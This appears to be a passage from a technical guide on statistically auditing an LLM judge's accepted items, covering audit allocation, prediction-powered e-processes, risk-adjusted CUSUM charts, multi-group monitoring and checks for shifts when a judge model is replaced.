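Experts check 500 of the day's 50,000 accepted items. The monitors described so far use data from only those 500, and every accepted item has the same chance of being audited. But a team usually knows something about an item before anyone checks it, such as its subject, its length or how confident the judge was. This information can help the team choose which items to audit and predict how many errors remain among the rest.

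### Auditing doubtful items more often

Suppose 10,000 of the accepted items are risky, with an error rate of 6%, and the other 40,000 are ordinary, with an error rate of 1%. That makes 600 + 400 = 1,000 errors in 50,000 items, or 2%. If the team audits risky items more often, it needs *inverse-probability weighting*, the correction described earlier, which weights each error found by 1/φ, where φ is that item's chance of an audit. The table shows four ways to allocate 500 audits a day.

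| Audit chance, risky and ordinary items | Errors found on average | Weight of each error | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1% | 6 + 4 | 100 and 100 | 0.63 points |
| 2% and 0.75% | 12 + 3 | 50 and 133 | 0.57 points |
| 3% and 0.5% | 18 + 2 | 33 and 200 | 0.63 points |
| 4% and 0.25% | 24 + 1 | 25 and 400 | 0.83 points |

All four plans give an estimate of 2% on average. Finding more errors doesn't always make the estimate more precise. The third plan finds twice as many errors as the first but is no more precise, because its estimate depends heavily on whether the audits of ordinary items find one, two or three errors. The second plan is as precise as 600 evenly spread audits.

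The best probability of auditing an item is proportional to the standard deviation of its outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) for an item with error probability p. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. An item that is six times as likely to be wrong should be only about 2.4 times as likely to be audited.

Nobody knows the true error probabilities, so the team must estimate them from earlier audits. Ameur and colleagues audit a random pilot round, then use its estimates to guide a second round. In their largest simulation, the variance was 1.8% above the best possible, compared with 7.7% for even auditing, so there was little to gain. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* reports a slightly larger gain in a simulation where a fifth of the items were much less predictable than the others. Its learned audit rule needed 10.4% fewer human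 labels than even auditing to reach the same precision. Auditing the items where the cheap judges were uncertain worked about as well as even auditing, and auditing the items where they disagreed worked markedly worse. A judge's uncertainty is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of how uncertain the expert's verdict is.

Large weights also limit the gambler's bets. To put an upper limit on the error rate, a gambler has to bet that the rate is below some value, such as 3%. Each accepted item then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

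1 − λ(weighted result − 0.03).

The weighted result is 0 for most items but 133 for an error in an ordinary item under the second plan. If λ is much above 0.0075, one such error makes the wealth negative, and Ville's limit on false alarms no longer applies. The largest safe bet is therefore about equal to the smallest audit chance.

### Predicting every item and correcting the predictions

The other approach is to give every accepted item a cheap score, perhaps from a second model, and use the audits to correct the score's bias. Let V be everything the team knows about an item before the audit, and m(V) the predicted probability that the item is wrong. Each item contributes

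m(V) + (R/φ)(Y − m(V)),

where R is 1 if an expert audits the item and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct item. An item without an audit contributes only its prediction.

Suppose an item has a predicted error probability of 3% and a 1% chance of being audited. It contributes 0.03 without an audit, −2.97 if an audit finds it correct and 97.03 if an audit finds it wrong. If its true error probability is 2%, these values average 0.03 + (0.02 − 0.03) = 0.02. The prediction cancels out, so the average is right even if the prediction is poor.

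The same correction works for a whole day. If the predictions add up to 1,500 errors among the 50,000 items and 15 among the 500 audited ones, but the experts find only 10 errors in the audited sample, the predictions are 5 too high in the sample and about 500 too high overall. The corrected total is 1,000.

Better predictions make this total more precise. With well-calibrated predictions and many more accepted items than audits, the variance falls by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Rare errors are hard to predict, so this fraction can be small. Knowing only whether an item is risky or ordinary makes 500 audits as informative as 510. If a second model instead flags 1,500 items a day, including 500 of the 1,000 errors, ρ² is still only about 0.15, and 500 audits are as informative as about 590. If the team also audits 4.2% of flagged items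 and 0.9% of the others, the same 500 audits are as informative as about 780. These figures assume that the team knows how often flagged and unflagged items are wrong.

### What the guarantee requires

Ameur and colleagues build an e-process from this formula. For each candidate error rate θ, they calculate

W = m(V) − θ + (R/φ)(Y − m(V))

for every item, whether or not it gets an audit. One set of gamblers multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW and another by 1 − λW, using several fixed values of λ. The e-process is the average of all their wealth. If θ is the true rate, W averages zero and the game is fair, so the e-process yields a confidence sequence in the usual way.

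The guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of the predictions, but it does have other conditions:

- The team knows each item's chance of an audit, and that chance never falls below a fixed floor.
- The predictions and the audit rule come from past data only. They may use what the team knows about the current item, but not the result of its audit.
- The expert labels are correct, and the true error rate is stable, or at least stays below the limit if the monitor only tests for a rise.

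The second condition rules out retraining the predictor on today's audits and then using it to score the same items. A predictor retrained this way could memorise the answers. Y − m(V) would then be zero for every audited item, and any bias in its predictions for the other items would go uncorrected.

The floor now limits bets in both directions. If the predictor is certain that an item is wrong and an audit finds it correct, W is about −99 when φ is 1%, so a large bet on a higher error rate could also bankrupt the gambler. Ameur and colleagues therefore keep λ below the smallest audit chance. A floor of 1% allows a bet of almost 1 per audit, close to the 1.02 that suited a rise from 2% to 4%. If the team then cuts the audit chance to 0.1% for a few items that look safe, the lower cap applies to every item, because the gambler has to choose λ before seeing the next one. The largest bet on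 an ordinary audit falls to 0.1. With a constant prediction of 2%, the wealth would take about 1,650 audits instead of 380 to reach 20 after the error rate rises to 4%.

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) gives a more general method. It calculates each bet's multiplier from the predicted outcome, then uses the audits to correct that multiplier. For an error rate, this reduces to 1 + λW. The method also works for other e-values built from bounded multipliers, including those used in change detectors.

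### A test with one label per step

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds predictions to the Podkopaev–Ramdas monitor, which uses labels alone. In its experiments, each step supplied one item with a true label and 15 without. A second model answered all 16, and its answers served as predicted labels. The estimate for each step was

η × (average predicted error on the 15 unlabelled items) + (true error − η × predicted error on the labelled item).

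The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions, and setting it to zero gives the monitor that uses labels alone. The researchers chose η from the previous 60 steps, which satisfies the condition about past data. The estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so they had to rescale it before calculating a bound. If η can be as high as 1, the estimate's possible range is three times as wide as a true label's, which makes the bound more conservative, especially early on.

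In the language-model test, a small model answered questions from several public question sets. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions that it could not answer correctly. The running mean error rate passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came about 220 steps later with predictions and about 250 steps later with labels alone, a modest gain that saved about 30 human labels. The researchers set the monitor to allow a false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for most audit teams.

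Better predictors helped more. The table gives the average step at which the alarm went off, with a fixed weight and with a weight learned from past data.

| Model supplying the predictions | Fixed weight (η = 1) | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With a fixed weight, using the weakest predictor was hardly better than using none. Even with the strongest, the alarm came 170 steps after the error rate passed its limit. More precise estimates can't remove the delay that comes from averaging over the whole history. The choice of questions may also have hurt the weaker predictors' performance, since the harder questions were ones that another Qwen model had failed.

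An image test gave similar results. The researchers gradually added noise to the pictures, and the error rate passed its limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with predictions and step 800 without them. A monitor that used no true labels had not raised an alarm by the end of the test.

### Where predictions helped more

Csillag and colleagues found a larger gain with a classifier that identifies types of forest cover. They revealed only about 0.5% of the true labels and corrupted more and more of them to imitate drift. A second model predicted the classifier's errors and learned from each new label. The monitor that corrected these predictions raised an alarm much earlier than one that used the labels alone. Auditing doubtful items at a higher rate made the alarm only slightly earlier and used slightly more labels. A monitor that used the predictions uncorrected raised the earliest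 alarm, but it was a false alarm because the error rate had not yet passed the limit. The label-free monitor in the image test had the opposite problem, which shows that uncorrected predictions can mislead in either direction.

The researchers also looked for an abrupt change, using a detector that starts a new confidence sequence at every step. It detected the change when it used predictions as well as labels, but not when it used labels alone.

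Predictions can also reduce the number of labels needed to measure a rate precisely. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* estimated how often a model's choice matched the human one on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to ten percentage points, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. In a separate simulation where every item was equally likely to be audited, it needed 36% fewer labels than a standard prediction-powered confidence sequence, partly because it used past audits to adjust how much it relied on the cheap judges. Choosing which items to audit saved much less, 10.4%.

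These savings may not carry over to the running example. The rates in these tests were between about 50% and 62%, and errors that occur in only 2% of items are usually harder to predict. The method also assumes that the population of items doesn't change. *CELEUS* avoids this problem by evaluating a fixed pool of items. It needed 54–62% fewer evaluations than its competitors, but a team with a continuing stream of items shouldn't expect savings of that size.

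### Auditing more as evidence builds

The team can also vary the number of audits over time. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) proposes a version of the CUSUM for when each observation costs money. While the running sum is at or above zero, the method takes every observation. When the sum falls below zero, it pauses and adds a fixed amount μ to the sum for each observation it skips, until the sum is back at zero. Stronger evidence that nothing is wrong therefore leads to a longer pause.

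When nothing has changed, the method takes about μ/(μ + d) of the possible observations, where d is the average amount by which one observation lowers the sum. In the running example, d is 0.0063, so setting μ to 0.0063 would skip about half of the possible audits.

Suppose experts can do up to 1,000 audits a day, but the budget covers an average of 500. With this method, they would do about 500 a day while the error rate was normal and close to 1,000 once evidence of a rise began to build. By a rough calculation, the alarm would come about 0.9 days after the error rate rose to 4%, compared with 1.5 days for a steady 500 audits a day with the same average run length (ARL) of 320 days. However, the experts would have to be available at short notice and report each result immediately.

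In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations, taking half of the observations lengthened the detection delay only slightly, and taking a quarter lengthened it by about six observations. The extra delay stayed the same when they required fewer false alarms. For the same budget, skipping observations at random took considerably longer to detect the change, because the random skipping continues after the change. Pausing doesn't cause extra false alarms, since the sum is never higher than that of an ordinary CUSUM on the same data. However, the method assumes that the team knows the error rates before and after the change.

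Other research favours a constant rate. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) tested audit rules that mix a constant probability with one based on uncertainty. The narrowest intervals tended to come from rules that were almost entirely constant. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies classifiers that have to request feedback. It proves that, for a given budget, its performance bound is best when the chance of a request stays constant.

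Varying the audit rate makes an estimate less precise, partly because the variance of a weighted estimate depends on 1/φ, where φ is the fraction of items audited. Suppose two days have the same number of items, and the team audits 0.5% on the first and 1.5% on the second. The two values of 1/φ add up to 200 + 67 = 267, compared with 100 + 100 = 200 if the team audits 1% on both days. The number of audits is the same, but the variance of the two-day average is about a third higher with the uneven rates.

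These findings don't contradict Banerjee and Veeravalli, because the aims are different. Estimating the average error rate requires good information from every day. Audits done long before a change do little to help detect it, so a team that only wants to detect changes can save its audits for when they matter. A team that wants both could keep a steady minimum of audits and add more as evidence of a rise in the error rate grows, as long as it sets each day's audit probability before seeing that day's results.

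### When the cheap score misses the new errors

A score that was useful last month may miss a new kind of error. Suppose a fault adds 1,000 errors a day and the second model flags none of them. Its predictions still add up to 1,000 errors, so a monitor using them alone would show 2% indefinitely. The corrected estimate rises to 4%, because an average day's audits find 20 errors when the model predicted 10. But the evidence for the rise comes entirely from the audits. The score now reduces the variance by only about 6%, down from 15%, and the alarm comes hardly any sooner than it would with labels alone.

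The judge's own output is often an especially weak score. Every item in the audit stream has already passed, so the verdict is the same for all of them, and the judge's confidence may barely distinguish correct passes from mistaken ones. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the shared errors described earlier suggest that the judge and the second model could both miss a new fault.

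Retraining the predictor on recent audits can restore some of its value, as long as it then scores only later items. But even audits would find only about ten of the new errors a day, so the predictor may need a week or more to learn what they have in common, and an alarm based on the audits would probably go off before then.

An unsuitable audit plan can slow that alarm. If the new errors all look ordinary, the plan that audits risky items at 3% and ordinary ones at 0.5% finds about five of them a day, compared with ten under even auditing. The two plans were equally precise before the fault, but afterwards the uneven plan's variance is about 50% higher than the even plan's. The plan that audits flagged items at 4.2% and the rest at 0.9% is much safer because it still finds about nine of the new errors a day.

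## Did the judge get worse, or did the tasks get harder?

Suppose that 80% of accepted items come from easy tasks, where 1% of them are wrong, and 20% come from hard tasks, where 6% are wrong. The overall error rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%.

Then a new customer brings difficult work, and the mix becomes 40% easy and 60% hard. The judge's error rate on each kind of task hasn't changed, but the overall rate rises to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%, and a CUSUM of all the audits raises an alarm after about a day and a half.

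A shift toward easier tasks can also hide a worse judge. Suppose the error rate on easy tasks stays at 1% and the rate on hard tasks rises from 6% to 11%, while the share of hard tasks falls from 20% to 10%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, which is still 2%. When the usual mix returns, the rate jumps to 3%, but the judge may have been worse for weeks by then.

### Splitting the change

The overall rate is the sum of each group's share of the accepted items multiplied by its error rate. A change in that sum has two parts:

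- the mix part: for each group, the change in its share times the average of its old and new error rates
- the within-group part: for each group, the change in its error rate times the average of its old and new shares

The two parts, summed over the groups, exactly equal the total change. Demographers make the same split when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures. The table shows this split for three changes from the original 2%, and the error rate on easy tasks is 1% throughout.

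| Change | Share of hard tasks | Error rate on hard tasks | Overall rate | Mix part | Within-group part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | 60% | 6% | 4% | +2.0 points | 0 |
| Worse judge, easier tasks | 10% | 11% | 2% | −0.75 points | +0.75 points |
| Worse judge, harder tasks | 40% | 8.5% | 4% | +1.25 points | +0.75 points |

In the last row, the new task mix alone would have raised the error rate by 1 point, and the worse judge alone would have raised it by 0.5. The other 0.5 comes from the judge getting worse at the tasks that became more common. Using averages splits that 0.5 equally between the two parts.

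If the team knows what kind of task each item came from, it can count each kind's share of all 50,000 accepted items and use the audits only to estimate error rates. A change in those rates can take a while to show. If 10% of tasks are hard, a day's audits include only 50 hard items, with an average of 3 errors at the old rate and 5.5 at the new one. The difference is much clearer in a week's audits, which include 350 hard items, with about 21 errors at the old rate and 38 or 39 at the new one.

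The within-group part can have causes other than the judge. The hard tasks may have become harder, the model that writes the answers may have got worse, or the auditors may have become stricter. The mix part can also come from the judge, because accepting more hard items changes the accepted mix even if the incoming tasks stay the same. Comparing the incoming mix with the accepted mix would show whether this happened.

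Both parts matter. 2,000 wrong items a day do the same damage whatever the cause, so an alarm caused by harder tasks is still a real one. But going back to an earlier version of the judge won't help if the judge hasn't changed. The team could instead set a stricter threshold for hard tasks or send more of them to experts. Feng and colleagues likewise argue that different kinds of shift need different handling, and suggest that hospital monitoring teams join staff mailing lists to hear about policy changes in advance. Similarly, an audit team could ask the sales department to announce new customers.

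### Scoring each error against its expected risk

Surgeons have the same problem, since some patients are more likely to die whoever operates. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, proposed a CUSUM that scores each outcome against the patient's expected risk. It tests whether every patient's odds of death, p/(1 − p), have risen by a factor R. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give the scores in a simple form:

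- a death scores ln(R/(1 − p + Rp))
- a survival scores ln(1/(1 − p + Rp))

Here p is the risk estimated before the operation. The chart then works like an ordinary CUSUM.

For audits, p is the usual error rate for that kind of task. With R = 2, an error on an easy task scores 0.683 and a correct item −0.010. On a hard task, the scores are 0.635 and −0.058, so an error counts slightly less than on an easy task and a correct item offsets almost six times as much. Once 60% of tasks are hard, the ordinary CUSUM's scores add up to +4.0 on an average day. The risk-adjusted scores add up to −5.6, so the risk-adjusted chart correctly indicates that the judge has not changed.

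Steiner and colleagues used records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998, counting deaths within 30 days of surgery. They used the first two years to estimate how the risk of death depended on the Parsonnet score, which combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors. The estimated risk ranged from 2.5% to 86%. They ran the charts on the later years. Trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, compared with 6.6% overall, and an ordinary CUSUM signalled in March 1995 that they were performing better than expected. It also signalled in late 1994 that one experienced surgeon was performing worse than expected. Both signals disappeared after risk adjustment, because the trainees had lower-risk patients and the experienced surgeon had higher-risk ones.

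The adjustment may still have been incomplete. If a trainee ran into serious trouble, an experienced surgeon took over and the case counted as the experienced surgeon's. An audit team would create a similar bias if it passed difficult items to a second judge halfway through and attributed all the resulting errors to that judge.

A risk-adjusted chart can also be slow when only one kind of task is affected, because it is designed to detect higher odds of error on every task. In the example where easier tasks hide a worse judge, the odds of error roughly double on hard tasks but stay the same on easy ones. By a rough calculation, a risk-adjusted CUSUM with one false alarm every 320 days would take a little over two weeks to signal. Separate CUSUMs for easy and hard tasks, with the same combined false-alarm rate, would take about six and a half days.

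Even with a correct risk model, the false-alarm rate changes when the case mix changes. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) calculates the effect for more than 100,000 patient mixes. A chart designed for an average run length (ARL) of 7,500 patients had an ARL of about 4,300 with a very high-risk mix and 12,400 with a very low-risk one. In the running example, the move to 60% hard tasks would cut the ARL from 320 days to about 160. High-risk cases carry more information, so evidence of a real change builds up faster, but so do chance runs. The team can restore the ARL by recalculating the threshold for the new mix. The actual changes in mix at the British hospital were milder, and no single year's mix moved the ARL by more than 10%.

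The simpler chart of observed minus expected errors can use the same expected risks. If the tasks get harder and the audits find 20 errors where the risk model predicts 20, the chart's line stays flat. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, colour the stretches of that line where a background CUSUM has signalled. They built such charts for 45 surgeons in Lyon. One surgeon finished 145 operations with 2.5 fewer serious complications than expected, but the coloured chart showed two bad stretches that together had about five more than expected.

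### When the risk model is out of date

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, shows how far a risk model can drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011, the predicted rate had risen to 7.6% and the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. On a chart that used the 2011 predictions, a hospital's death rate could have doubled from 2.8% to 5.6% and still looked better than expected. EuroSCORE still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so testing its rankings would not have revealed the problem.

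Steiner and colleagues recommend running a second CUSUM to detect improvement. If it signals, performance may have improved or the predicted risks may be too high, and the team should re-estimate the risks in either case. Predicted risks that are too low will make an unchanged judge look worse, for example when a new kind of task has a 6% error rate but the model predicts the lower rate of easy tasks.

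Updating the risk model often is also risky. If the team refits it every month on the latest audits, a judge that slowly gets worse will raise its own expected error rate. Steiner and colleagues made this objection to an earlier surgical chart that kept updating its standard. It is safer to fit the model on a period that people have checked and to update it only after investigating why the rates changed.

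The judge should not decide which tasks count as hard. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons who rate their own patients' risk can overstate it, knowingly or not, so that they always seem to do better than predicted. Similarly, if a new version of a judge rated more items as difficult, its errors would seem more acceptable.

### Reusing a judge's measured error rates

The shortcut mentioned earlier, in which a team measures a judge's error rates once and reuses them, depends on a simple correction. Let s₀ and α₀ be the measured shares of correct and wrong items that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts a share q of new items, the corrected estimate of the share that is truly correct is

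(q − α₀)/(s₀ − α₀).

This is the formula from the first section, q = sθ + α(1 − θ), solved for θ. It works only if s and α are the same on the new material. Ameur and colleagues prove that if they are actually s\* and α\*, the estimate is off by

[θ(s\* − s₀) + (1 − θ)(α\* − α₀)]/(s₀ − α₀),

even with unlimited data. The proof substitutes the true q into the estimate and subtracts θ. It assumes that the judge's mistakes depend on the item and not on who produced it, so this bias can arise even if the judge has no favourites.

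The estimate can move in the wrong direction. Take the judge from the first section, with s₀ = 98% and α₀ = 18%, and suppose that new material makes it accept 36% of wrong items. As before, it accepts 91.8% of all items, and 3.9% of those are wrong. Only 90% of incoming items are correct, but the old error rates would imply that 92.25% are, and that only 1.5% of accepted items are wrong. The judge accepts more items because it is missing more errors, but with the old error rates the increase looks like better material. Random audits would show the true error rate of 3.9% among accepted items.

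The web-browsing benchmark mentioned earlier, AgentRewardBench, suggests that such changes can be large. The worst of three judges recognized 84% of successes in short runs but only 18% in long ones, and the other two fell from 88% to 36% and 48%. When analysts estimated the judges' error rates from other agents' runs, the corrected success rates ranged from 18.6 percentage points too low to 9.7 too high. Ameur and colleagues quote these figures from an earlier analysis that they didn't rerun.

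Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote can make it miss more successes. If a judge recognises 18% of successes in long runs, the majority of three independent answers would recognise only about 9%. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each type of task can help, but it takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 types of agent run, defined by length, subject and tool use. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new runs belonged to types with enough data, and the corrected success rates were off by an average of 19 percentage points. With 4,800 labels, they were still off by 8 points. Random audits of 12% of the new runs kept the average error to 2 points.

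### Alarms that watch only the tasks

Teams can also monitor the incoming tasks. Because this needs no expert labels, it can sometimes give a useful warning before the first audit. For example, Feng and colleagues describe a model that predicted which emergency patients would need hospital admission. It became less accurate when COVID-19 changed inputs such as patients' breathing rates and how they arrived.

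But with 50,000 items a day, even trivial changes in the tasks are easy to detect. If the share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 21%, the change is more than five times the usual sampling error. Yet it raises the overall error rate only from 2% to 2.05%, or 25 more wrong items a day, which hardly justifies an alarm. An alarm based on the tasks would also miss a faulty update to the judge, because the update wouldn't change the tasks.

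The mix is more useful for forecasting the overall error rate. If the error rate is 1% on easy items and 6% on hard ones, the overall rate will reach 3% when 40% of the accepted items are hard, so the team can set an alarm at that share. The alarm would catch a large change in mix on the first day. The forecast assumes that the error rates within each group are still correct, so the team has to keep auditing both groups.

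### Detecting harmful changes without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to detect harmful changes without new expert labels. They train a second model to predict the first one's errors, then use labelled data from a healthy period to choose a score above which an item counts as suspicious. After that, they track only the share of suspicious items and raise an alarm when a confidence sequence shows that it has risen too far.

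The second model in the earlier example flagged 1,500 accepted items a day, 1,000 of them wrongly. If flags rise to 2,500 and at most 1,000 are still false, at least 1,500 accepted items must be wrong, an error rate of at least 3%. This relies on the method's central assumption that the share of items that are flagged but correct, averaged over time, does not rise above its healthy level. If that holds, the method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

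The assumption fails if the second model starts flagging correct items because their subject is unfamiliar. In the example, 1,000 extra false flags would produce the same count as 1,000 new errors, and only auditing the items would show which had happened. Like any monitor that relies on predictions alone, the method can also miss a new kind of error. Its guarantee covers only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm isn't evidence that the judge is sound.

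Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they put the predicted errors straight into the Podkopaev–Ramdas monitor, it detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. But they created the shifts by leaving certain kinds of cases out of the first model's training data and bringing them back later, which probably made the errors easier to predict than those caused by a faulty judge.

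A test with US census data used natural differences between states and years. The new method detected 48% of the harmful shifts with 2% false alarms, while the simpler method detected 1%. Detecting about half of the harmful shifts without labels is valuable when outcomes take years to arrive, as they can with loans. An audit team gets its labels within days, so the method would be better as an early warning than as a replacement for audits.

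### One monitor for each kind of task

A fault that affects only one kind of task can be hard to see in the overall error rate. Suppose there are 20 task groups, each with 25 audits a day and a 2% error rate. If the rate in one group rises to 10%, the overall rate rises only to 2.4%. Li found in practice that a pooled monitor could miss a local change like this. The table gives approximate figures comparing a pooled CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 4% with separate CUSUMs designed to detect a rise to 10%.

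| Monitor | Time between false alarms from any chart | Delay in detecting the faulty group |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled CUSUM | 320 days | 35 days |
| 20 separate CUSUMs, each with an ARL of 320 days | 16 days | 2.5 days |
| 20 separate CUSUMs, each with an ARL of 6,400 days | 320 days | 4 days |

Separate charts detect the fault much sooner, but without a correction they raise 20 times as many false alarms. Making each chart's ARL 20 times as long removes the extra false alarms and adds only about a day and a half to the detection delay, because a CUSUM's delay grows with the logarithm of its ARL. This is the Bonferroni correction applied to charts instead of days.

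The team should choose the groups before it looks at the errors. Someone who searches a month of audits for a combination of subject, length and customer that looks bad will almost certainly find one. Very small groups don't help much, since it would take weeks to detect even a large rise in the error rate of a group with two audits a day.

### Error over patience

When a monitor covers many groups, the team may care less about the number of false alarms than about the share of reported groups that haven't changed. The average of this share is the *false discovery rate*. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that no monitor with a finite ARL can keep this rate below 100% in every situation. If no group has changed and the team waits for the first alarm, that alarm will eventually come and every reported group will be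 a false discovery.

They therefore divide the error by the average length of monitoring and take the worst case over all possible changes and all rules for when to stop. They call this worst-case ratio *error over patience*. If this ratio is at most α, a team that monitors for an average of B steps has a false discovery rate of at most αB, even if it decides when to stop by looking at the results.

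Their main method gives each group an e-detector, the sum of restarted bets described earlier, and compares the scores at each step:

1. Rank the K groups from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Find the largest number r for which the top r scores are all at least K/(αr).
3. Report those r groups, or none if no r qualifies.

In the example with 20 groups, each group gets 750 audits in a month. Setting α to 0.1/750 keeps the false discovery rate to at most 10% over that month. A single group then needs a score of 150,000 to be reported, but if five groups look bad together, each needs only 30,000. A simpler version always requires K/α, here 150,000, and limits the average number of false reports to 0.1 over the month. Neither version requires the groups to be independent, which helps because a fault in the judge could affect many groups at once. But each e-detector must remain valid when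 the decision to stop uses results from all the groups.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams for 400 steps. In some runs nothing changed, and in others the means of 10 or 50 streams rose by half a standard deviation after step 100. The table gives the chance of any false alarm when nothing changed and the average time needed to identify 80% of the changed streams.

| Method | Chance of a false alarm | Steps needed, 10 changed | Steps needed, 50 changed |
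|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Same high threshold for every stream | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Threshold that falls as more streams look bad | 3% | 85 | 77 |

They also tested an older method that limits the false discovery rate to 5% at any date fixed in advance. When they used its first alarm as the reporting date instead, it falsely reported a change in 91% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Audit teams usually act when an alarm goes off, so a guarantee for fixed dates would give them little protection.

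It takes more evidence to identify which streams have changed than to detect that at least one has. In the same study, methods that combined evidence from all the streams usually raised an alarm sooner, especially when many streams changed, but they didn't identify the streams responsible. A team could therefore run a pooled monitor to detect small rises in error rates across all tasks alongside group monitors to detect local faults, and divide its allowance for false alarms between them.

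## What happens when the judge is replaced by a new version?

Suppliers release new models every few months, and teams rewrite their judges' instructions even more often. Either change creates a new version of the judge, with its own error rate on each kind of task. Unlike a gradual shift in the tasks or an unannounced change by a supplier, a planned update has a known date, so the team can test the new version before relying on it.

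### Three ways the scores can change

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher. They compared consecutive versions from three families of open models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. Both versions in each pair scored the same machine-learning research proposals under the same instructions. The table gives the results for the main pool of proposals, with average shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

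| Version change | Average shift | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | Scores rose overall |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | Proposals changed order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 93% of proposals got the same score |

Zhang and Yang call these changes of origin, order and resolution. A pure change of origin is easy to correct. If a judge passes items that score at least 7, and a new version adds one point to every score, raising the pass mark to 8 restores the old decisions.

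Adjusting the pass mark cannot correct for a new judge that ranks items in a different order. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. No pass mark could reproduce Gemma 3's selection, but the new selection may have been better, because Gemma 4's scores matched human reviewers' ratings more closely than those of any other model in the study.

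Mistral Small 3.2 lost resolution, meaning that its scores hardly distinguished one proposal from another. Any pass mark would have accepted or rejected nearly all of them. The model still wrote specific reasons for each score, so someone who read a few of its explanations might have noticed nothing wrong. When the researchers asked it to list defects instead, its lists still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. Paraphrasing the instructions partly fixed the problem, which did not occur when the same model reviewed code.

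Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise, since the selection also changes when the same version scores everything twice. In a separate set of runs, the version change added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

### A test with about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on an anchor set before it scores anything important. Theirs had 48 proposals, of which 12 were sound, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary. Scoring them several times with both versions takes about 200 calls. The team then asks three questions in order:

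1. Have the scores collapsed? If more than half of them are the same, or the sound and flawed items score less than 0.30 SD apart, *withhold* the new version.
2. Has the order changed? If the two versions' rankings agree less well than each version agrees with itself on a second run, *rescore* the items with the new version or keep the old one.
3. Has only the origin moved? If the versions disagree about passing more than 10% of the items, *calibrate* the new scores against the anchors.

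They fixed these thresholds before trying the test on two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its "flash" model. Both pairs still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, and the test result for both was to calibrate.

The researchers checked the GPT result on 220 more proposals. The shift was larger on these, at 0.73 SD, and the versions disagreed about whether to pass 33% of them, compared with 12.5% of the anchors. Calibration reduced the disagreement to 19%. It was therefore the right remedy, as the anchor results had indicated, but the problem was larger than those results had suggested. For Gemma, the anchors had given too high an estimate of the average shift.

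The test has had little independent checking. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of the data from the three open families, and neither commercial pair warranted a "withhold" or "rescore" verdict. The gap between sound and flawed anchors was also an unreliable warning of Mistral's collapse, since it fell below 0.30 SD only about half of the time when the researchers resampled the anchors. The share of identical scores was a much clearer signal.

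### Are newer versions better judges?

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, registered hypotheses before collecting any data, then compared judges on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes shifted the average mark by more than chance could explain, but not all in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite.

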